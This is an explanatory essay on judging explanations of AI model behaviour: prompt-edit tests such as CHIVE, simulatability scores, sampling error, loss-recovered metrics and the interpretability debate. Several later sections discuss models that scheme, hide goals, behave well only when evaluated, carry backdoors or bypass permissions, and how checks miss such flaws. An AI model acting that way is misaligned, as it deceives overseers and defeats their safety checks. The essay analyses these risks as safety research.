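Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that every network that generalises well contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, expressed in the concepts it learned, to which other explanations can be faithful. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. They argue that it would likewise be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted a network's activity layer by layer, even under interventions, but was far from the truth.

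The argument gives a good reason to trust an explanation that passes many demanding tests, but it doesn't show that only one explanation can pass them. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed the same tests, and they can't all describe the one true mechanism. A record of every calculation would be unique but too long to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision for a shorter account depends on its purpose.

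A slightly less faithful explanation can also be the better one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for comparing two pairs, except that one pair of different objects puts it into the state that normally means "same", so it gives the wrong answer. We could add this exception to the algorithm and get a perfect match, but the wrong answer would not count as a mistake relative to the amended algorithm. The simpler algorithm has a slightly lower IIA, but with it we can explain that the network answered wrongly because it represented two different objects as the same.

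## Testing explanations of language models by editing the prompt

Anyone who can use a chatbot can edit the prompt and see whether the reply changes. The edit is an intervention on the model's input, so it can test a causal explanation of the reply. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations, which most people who want to explain a reply can't see. Often even the company that trained the model doesn't know what caused the reply.

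### Scoring an explanation when nobody knows the true cause

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was misleading, and we can tell this without knowing how the model arrived at its answer about eagles. Harding and colleagues build on a similar idea from philosophy, that explaining an event means helping someone answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

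*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) splits simulatability into two measures. People read an explanation and infer the model's answers to related questions, skipping questions for which it implies no answer. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers. Generality is how varied the questions are, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs.

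For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one case, GPT-4 said that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but it then answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how convincing people found an explanation, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Training models to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations better guides to the models' behaviour.

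Precision doesn't account for what a reader could have guessed from the original answer alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The NSG is the share of a reader's prediction errors that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Most pairs came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five other AI models acted as readers and predicted the answers. The NSG was between 11% and 37%. It was below 100% partly because the models' answers were somewhat random. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG was 35.6%, and a predictor that always knew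 the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its stated principle was to avoid active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

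The gain also depends on who reads the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted better without them. The judges also differed in which kind of edit showed the largest gain. A simulatability score therefore needs a description of the reader and the test questions.

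### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Earlier tests often planted a known cue in the prompt, such as a hint about the right answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead study behaviours that occur without planted cues. Their automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
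2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for each response.
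4. A judge model rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept investigations with an average rating of at least 8.

In the paper's main example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated max as the top of the range. The agent attributed this error to the misleading parameter names. One investigation costs about $2.

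| Prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names max and min | 87% |
| The function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% |
| A request to find bugs | 43% |
| Names changed to range and offset | 20% |
| Only max changed, to a | 17% |
| Names changed to multiplier and offset | 10% |
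| Only min changed, to offset | 7% |
| Names changed to a and b | 3% |

These results support the explanation well. Changing either name removes most of the errors, so the two names work like the two matches in the forest fire that needs both. But the agent's written report goes beyond the evidence in two places. It lists the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to stay helpful as "refuted", although asking for bugs halved the error rate. It also says 97% of answers were correct with the names a and b, but the fixed question counts a response as free of the error even if it gives no range. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they base their evaluation on the measured rates.

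### A change in rate as a causal claim

A chatbot's response depends on both the prompt and random draws. In the causal model, these draws are background variables, so a context consists of a prompt and one set of draws. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of models' explanations that treat a single run as conclusive. For Gemma, the causal claim is that changing the names from a and b to max and min raises the probability of the error on this prompt from about 0.03 to about 0.87. The 0.87 figure is the sufficiency score of the original names when K contains only this prompt and all possible draws.

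For the necessity score, we would want to know how many of the 26 errors would have disappeared if we had changed the names but kept the same draws. CHIVE makes new draws for each edit, so it can't match individual responses, but the rates still set limits. The error remained in only 1 of 30 responses, so at least 25 of the 26 errors, or 96%, would have disappeared. For the added comment, which left 22 errors, the share is between 4/26 and 8/26, or 15% and 31%. (These limits treat the measured rates as exact.)

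An edit can also affect responses without changing how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour occurs half the time both before and after the edit, the edit may have made no difference to any response, or it may have reversed the result for every set of random draws.

### Sampling error and irrelevant edits

The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error in a rate p estimated from n independent responses, is

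SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With n = 30 and p = 0.5, the standard error of a rate is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, or about 13 points, because both rates contribute error.

| Responses per prompt | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of a difference | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
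| 10 | 16 points | 22 points | ±44 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 13 points | ±25 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 7 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | ±7 points |

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that the edit changes the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15, and leave out anything in between. An edit with no effect is therefore very unlikely to be counted as having one. If both true rates are 50%, a gap of at least 50 points appears by chance in about one in 7,000 comparisons when each rate is measured from 30 responses, and in about one in 24 when each is measured from 10. It is more common for an edit with a real effect to be counted as having none. Even with 30 responses per rate, an edit that lowers the true rate from 65% to 35% has about a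 one in nine chance of producing a measured change of 15 points or less.

The original rate may also be too high, because CHIVE calculates it from the same responses in which it first detected the behaviour. An edit that has no effect can therefore seem to reduce the rate. A fresh sample would correct this, as it does when a program picks the best of many explanations. The researchers did have an agent repeat the edits, and about 90% of the claims held up.

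The standard error formula works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With no errors in 30 responses, it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For Gemma's error, the 95% Wilson intervals are 70% to 95% with the original names and 0.6% to 17% with the names a and b.

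Larger samples also reveal effects from edits that don't change the prompt's meaning. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% for "R.A. Fisher". One passage in the paper also gives the second question a slightly different ending, so the full stops may not explain the whole difference. With 168,700 responses to each version, chance can't explain the gap, but the full stops aren't a sensible reason for the answer. They propose collecting responses to several rewordings with the same meaning, and counting an edit as effective only if its rate of yes answers differs enough from the rates for all of them.

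A yes-or-no question may miss changes that matter in open-ended replies. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the distribution of replies before and after an edit, using numerical representations of the replies' meaning.

### Whether reading activations helps to predict the result

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to test three tools that translate a model's activations into words. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into features with short labels. All three had helped researchers find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them.

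AI predictors read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives their AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
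|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also found no benefit when they studied a different model, allowed more tool calls or had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

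The tools' output usually appears to describe both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found an explicit statement of the link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. It filled in "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which also appeared in the prompt as a default value for another of Gemma's tools. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor expected that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

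Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in earlier tests because training a model to have a hidden behaviour fills its activations with unusual concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, so it is available to the predictor without a tool.

They also describe their test as a stand-in for harder cases. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result, but no clean edit can show whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The predictors could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how high a score is possible under these rules.

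In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that they tested simpler behaviours than those Anthropic uses such tools to examine in its safety reports, and that more sophisticated behaviours may leave clearer traces in the activations. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until there is better evidence.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

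Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether a prompt edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. The result also held for prompts from an automated safety-testing tool that supplied none of the training data.

The training also helped with planted hints, which the training data did not target, but the results were uneven. In one test, users gave an opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. When this opinion had changed the model's answer, the trained 8B model correctly reported the effect 82% of the time, compared with 11% for the trained 397B model. Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects that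 were often wrong.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, likewise found that success with hints can overstate what a model has learned. They rewarded a model for written reasoning that helped another model predict the first model's answers to edited questions. This raised the score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points, but raised accuracy on more general questions by only 2. The gains also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer.

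Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, making the training data out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the effect of removing a cue, while penalising changes in their other behaviour. When the original and trained versions still behaved differently, the explanations matched the trained version in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task, even though the training data described the original. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original version better.

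Researchers disagree about whether models have special access to the causes of their own behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of hints on itself better than other models did. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher on NSG than other models' explanations of the same answers. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two models on the same data, and suggest the effect may be fragile or may need more training data when the behaviours are varied.

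Another approach is to ask the model to propose an edit that would change its answer, which is simple to check by running the edited prompt. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that larger ones were much more likely to propose an edit that worked.

### What a few edits leave untested

An edit may change more than the investigator intended. In CHIVE, a judge flagged about a tenth of the edits for changing several things at once. Even a small edit can have an effect with more than one possible explanation. One user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but Qwen3-8B described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, it did so in only 3. The model's knowledge of Wilson is the likely cause, but the new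 name also makes the whole story more obviously fictional. Using another real president's name would help separate these possibilities.

Changing only one thing at a time can miss redundant causes. If two instructions are each enough to produce a behaviour, a test has to delete both to reveal their effect, but CHIVE's filter against edits that change several things could exclude that test. Mayne and colleagues allow two features to change at once, partly because models may use features in combination.

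Choosing which edits to test also means choosing the context distribution, so the investigator has to imagine the contexts in which an explanation might fail. If an explanation correctly predicts the results of ten edits drawn at random from all relevant edits, it could still fail for up to 26% of the rest, with 95% confidence. But an agent picks its edits with particular explanations in mind, so even this limit may not hold. The experiments on Gemma all used versions of one function, so they don't show how often the names max and min mislead it in other code.

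An explanation can also lead to correct predictions while naming the wrong cause. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. Anyone who believed this would correctly predict the same choice whenever the list was the same. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Tests on real records have a similar weakness. When two features usually change together, an explanation that names the wrong one can still improve predictions.

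Even edits that separate such causes test only inputs and outputs, so claims about the internal computation still need interchange interventions or similar tests.

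## Deciding whether a partial explanation is good enough to rely on

Whether a score is high enough depends on what someone will do with the explanation. A programmer with a buggy script can act on an explanation that fails one time in five, because a failed fix costs a few minutes. A company that cites an explanation as a reason to release a model may need it to hold in contexts that occur once in a million conversations. It therefore makes sense to start from the decision:

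1. Name the decision, and what the person would do without the explanation.
2. Estimate the cost of relying on the explanation in a context where it fails.
3. Choose the score that measures this kind of failure, and a context set K that contains the cases the decision affects.
4. Compare the lower end of the score's interval with the threshold that the costs imply.

If all failures cost about the same, the threshold is easy to compute. Suppose it costs c to handle a case without the explanation, for example by checking it by hand, and L to rely on the explanation where it fails. If the explanation holds in a share s of cases, relying on it costs (1 − s)L on average, which is less than c when

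s > 1 − c/L.

If checking costs $10 and a failure costs $50, a score above 0.8 is enough. If a failure costs $10,000, the score must exceed 0.999, and if it costs $100 million, the score must exceed 0.9999999.

If some failures cost more than others, the explanation with the higher score can be the worse choice. An explanation that fails in 5% of contexts, at $10 per failure, costs an average of 50 cents per case, while one that fails in 0.1% of contexts, at $10,000 per failure, costs an average of $10.

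### Debugging, refused loans and safety

| | Debugging a common error | Answering a person refused a loan | Assuring that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this change remove most of the errors? | What caused this refusal, and what would reverse it? | Does the model do serious harm in any context? |
| Contexts that matter | Inputs that produce the error | This application and realistic changes to it | Everything the model may meet, including attacks |
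| Cost of a failure | Another attempt | Someone acts on a wrong reason | Possibly irreversible harm |
| Evidence needed | The share of errors that the fix removes | A test on this application | A proof, or a bound that covers rare contexts |

On the podcast AXRP (2023), Stephen Casper said that finding and fixing bugs is the use of interpretability with the broadest appeal. A network can pass its test set and still be faulty, and relying on such tests can reinforce biases in the data. An explanation used for debugging only has to suggest a fix, because the programmer can then test the fix directly. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers worked this way to look for the causes of misaligned replies. They first selected the internal features whose activity differed most between a model before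 and after a problematic round of training, then sampled responses to examine those features. Selecting some wrong features in the first step did little harm, but the researchers would not go on to examine a real cause if they missed it there.

The necessity score can overstate how often a fix will work. In the message filter, "it contains a link" has a necessity score of 0.976, but removing the link clears only 88% of the flagged messages that contain one, because some also contain a banned word.

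An average score is the wrong kind of evidence for explaining an individual loan refusal. If a lender refuses 100,000 people and gives them all a reason with a necessity score of 0.976, about 2,400 of them receive a reason that played no part in their refusal. The lender can avoid this by running its system on altered versions of each application. It can test whether the stated reason was part of a cause, and separately whether the change the applicant is considering would lead to approval. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has named high-stakes financial settings among those where people avoid using AI because a few mistakes could do great harm.

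A safety explanation has to account for an absence of harm, much like explaining "no tumour" on a brain scan. As with the scans, nearly any explanation of a model's good behaviour gets a high sufficiency score unless the contexts considered (K) are mainly ones in which harm is a real possibility.

Safety reports also contain implicit causal claims. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it not considered this legitimate, and a reading of its activations doesn't establish that. They add that researchers often take such readings after the model has acted, when the activations may reflect a memory of deception instead of an intention to deceive.

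### The requests that 99.9% leaves out

Suppose an explanation of a chatbot's behaviour holds on 99.9% of its 10 million daily requests. It fails on the other 10,000 requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. To fail less than once a day on average, it would have to hold on more than 99.99999% of requests. Showing this by random sampling would take about 30 million successes in a row, which is the number of requests the chatbot gets in three days.

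The harm also depends on how the failures are distributed. If a million people each send ten requests a day, the 10,000 daily failures could be spread evenly, so that a typical user meets one every 100 days. They could also all fall on the same 1,000 people, for whom the explanation never holds.

We should expect an explanation's failures to cluster because they often share a cause. In the filter, adding a link fails to produce a flag in 18% of contexts, all of them messages from known senders. For known senders, the explanation fails 90% of the time. Search methods that reward coverage also leave clusters of failures, because they find the common mechanisms first and leave the rare ones unexplained.

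Some failures occur because someone, or the model itself, selects the context. An attacker who finds one failing request can send it repeatedly. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano writes that current AI systems are fully aware when someone is evaluating them, and that a model that wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. No sample of evaluations would include the contexts in which such a model behaves differently, so its measured score could be perfect.

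One way to handle the cases a partial explanation doesn't cover is to detect them. Mark Xu, in another episode of AXRP (2023), describes mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags a case when the system produces its output by an unusual mechanism, even if the output looks normal. Reviewing the 10,000 requests at five minutes each would keep about 100 reviewers busy for eight hours a day, while about ten would be enough if the explanation held on 99.99% of requests. This depends on recognising whether the usual mechanism was at work in each request, and we can't learn how to do that from an average score.

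### Why 99.9% of the loss is a different claim

Researchers who explain a network's internal computation often report the fraction of loss recovered. An explanation that recovers 99.9% of the loss can easily be mistaken for one that works on 99.9% of inputs. Suppose a language model has an average loss of 2 per token and the baseline has a loss of 7, so there are 5 points to recover. The table shows four explanations that fail in different ways.

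| Tokens on which the explanation fails | Extra loss on each | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.005 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 99.999% |

The first two have the same score, although one is slightly wrong everywhere and the other is badly wrong in a few places. The last could miss a dangerous behaviour entirely and still have the best score. The error rate per token also differs from the error rate per request. If one token in 1,000 goes wrong at random, 63% of 1,000-token replies contain at least one wrong token.

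High percentages of recovered loss are also easier to reach than they sound, because much of the loss concerns simple regularities. *Dmitry's Koan* points out that a table of short word sequences and their frequencies recovers most of a large language model's loss, yet predicts text worse than a much smaller neural network. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its outputs much, since the remaining 5% could be enough for many of the most common tokens.

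The percentage of loss an explanation recovers can be misleading when the baseline is poor. In one application of causal scrubbing, an explanation recovered 72% of the loss of a network that judged whether sequences were balanced. But the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 a program would have had if it ignored the sequence and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced".

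Even an explanation that truly accounts for 100% of a model's loss may not be good enough to rely on. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on artificial examples with known answers. The method confirmed the correct explanations, but it also accepted some incorrect ones that raised the loss on some inputs and lowered it on others, so the errors cancelled out in the average. Even checking the loss on each input separately can't reveal a failure in contexts that the dataset lacks. For example, if a model acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power, and the dataset contains no such chance, the explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" accounts for all of the loss.

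### The dispute over the unexplained remainder

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how useful a nearly complete explanation would be. Some think that if people could explain 99.9% of a model's loss on its training data, and confirmed the explanation with a test such as causal scrubbing, they would probably understand almost everything interesting the model learned in training. A scheming model, one that hides its real goals, would probably reason about those goals on a fairly large share of inputs, so an explanation this complete would have to include that reasoning. The same researchers grant that the missing 0.1% could be what matters, and that it could come from something other than ordinary training, such as a backdoor someone inserted.

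Others think interpretability is valuable for alignment mostly if it can guarantee that nothing was missed. On this view, checking only part of a model's work makes alignment hardly any easier, and partial methods are useful mainly as steps towards complete ones.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris (2023) debated how much of a model's performance an explanation must capture. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would predict text no better than the older GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% might therefore cover only abilities that had never been a safety concern.

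Neel Nanda found this point compelling but thought the important differences between the two models probably lie in a few crucial places, rather than in a small improvement everywhere. He expected models to consist largely of simple heuristics that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach. Part of any shortfall might come from the test itself, since replacing activations pushes a network into unusual states. But he agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would need something like 99.9%.

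Explanations at the time were far from these figures. Nanda's best example was an explanation of a single attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying of earlier text. It recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered only 30% to 40%.

The sceptics in the dialogue also doubted that a complete explanation would rule out scheming, because a huge program with readable variables could still scheme through interactions that nobody foresaw. They did not expect this kind of research to lower their odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, which would still leave someone who starts at 10% with about 1.1%. Evidence that a model is scheming would be easier to get, because an explanation can identify an input on which the model misbehaves, and anyone can then run that input.

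In a reply to the dialogue, John Wentworth proposed looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the system. Such a finding needs high precision, perhaps 99% or more, but it doesn't have to include the whole mechanism. It also rules out many other influences. In the filter, for example, the rule "if the sender is unknown, a link always triggers a flag" covers only some messages, but it holds for those without exception.

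Several later arguments hold that an explanation can be useful without providing a guarantee. One is that no other safety method provides a guarantee either, so even 90% understanding is worth having for monitoring and for investigating incidents, especially if its mistakes differ from those of other methods. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that guarantees may still be possible, because people prove important properties of software they use, even if proofs about how arbitrary programs behave on unfamiliar inputs may be impossible. This comparison is only partly encouraging, because programmers usually write such software with a precise specification in mind, and nobody has one for "does no serious harm".

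Christiano still aims for full mechanistic explanations. If researchers knew why a model's predictions are accurate on the training data, they could predict when accuracy would fall on other data, for instance because the model gives true answers only on inputs it classifies as training data. He gives his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. One assumption behind the plan is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than a 50% chance of being true.

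Much of this disagreement is about which decision the explanation should support. A 90% explanation can be worth the effort for monitoring if it catches problems that other methods miss. But those who demand a guarantee have the better argument when the explanation is used to claim that a model is safe, because the most important contexts may be rare ones that contribute very little to the loss.

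### When the score becomes a target

A score that predicts well when nobody is trying to raise it can stop predicting well once people select for it. Suppose 20% of newly trained models have a dangerous flaw, and a check based on explanations catches 90% of the flawed models and passes all the others. Then 2.4% of the models that pass are flawed. That percentage stays the same if the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one from scratch.

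Suppose a developer keeps revising a flawed model until it passes a check. Each revision has a 2% chance of removing the flaw and a 10% chance of hiding it from the check. When the model passes, the chance that it still has the flaw is 10/12, or 83%. The check hasn't changed, but the revisions have selected for models whose flaws it can't detect. Training a model directly on the check's output has the same effect faster. People can also select for hidden flaws without noticing, by trying new designs until they no longer see a problem.

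This also makes explanation methods hard to test. One obvious test is to build a model that schemes on purpose and see whether the method detects it. The sceptics in the dialogue point out that if the builders may use only simple techniques, the model may be easier to detect than one that schemes naturally. If they may use any technique, they can optimise the model against the method until the method fails, even if it would have caught a natural schemer.

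Changing what an explanation's score measures is an easier way to raise it than learning more about the system. For example, removing known senders from K raises the link's scores from (0.976, 0.82) to (1, 1) without any new knowledge of the filter. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* asks researchers to be honest about whether they aim to understand a model or to improve a metric. Either aim can be reasonable, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

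Fixing K, its weights and the explanandum before the search prevents the simplest of these problems. It also helps to keep one test out of the search and report how many candidates or revisions came before the final one. The reserved test works only while nobody acts on its results, because a developer who revises a model after it fails that test is now selecting on the test too.

### What to report

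Readers can apply this reasoning only if the report includes the method used to produce the score. The choice of contexts matters as much as the score itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes features inside language models that seemed to have precise meanings until people watched them more closely. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

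The report should also list rival explanations, including the one a person would give without special tools. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in AI companies' safety reports lack this comparison, so readers usually can't tell how much a tool added to what was already visible in the conversation. They suggest separating the two kinds of information.

For the message filter, a complete report fits in a table:

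| Item | Entry for the message filter |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to try removing links as a way to reduce flags |
| Output explained | The filter flags the message (F = 1), which happens to 46% of all messages |
| Facts named | The message contains a link (A = 1) |
| Causal model | F = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, where B is an unknown sender and C a banned word; Halpern's modified definition of cause |
| K and its weights | All eight combinations; 50% of messages have a link, 80% an unknown sender and 10% a banned word, independently |
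| Necessity (α) | 0.976; between 0.968 and 0.983 if unknown senders make up 75% to 85% of messages |
| Sufficiency (β) | 0.82; between 0.775 and 0.865 for the same range |
| How contexts were sampled | No sampling; the scores come from all eight contexts |
| Known failures | With a known sender and no banned word, adding a link has no effect. With a known sender and a banned word, the word alone causes the flag |
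| Rival explanations tried | Unknown sender (0.909, 0.55); link and unknown sender (1, 1); banned word (1, 1) |

α and β were calculated exactly, so their ranges reflect uncertainty about the mix of messages, not sampling error. If someone had instead estimated β by adding a link to 740 random messages, the entry would give the number flagged (607), a 95% interval and the source of the messages, such as last month's logs. The Wilson interval would be 0.79 to 0.85, narrower than the more cautious 0.77 to 0.87 from Hoeffding's inequality.

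The table supports the decision in its first row, because removing links is easy to try and would clear most of the flagged messages that contain them. It doesn't justify telling a particular sender that a link caused the flag. Someone would first have to check whether that sender was unknown.
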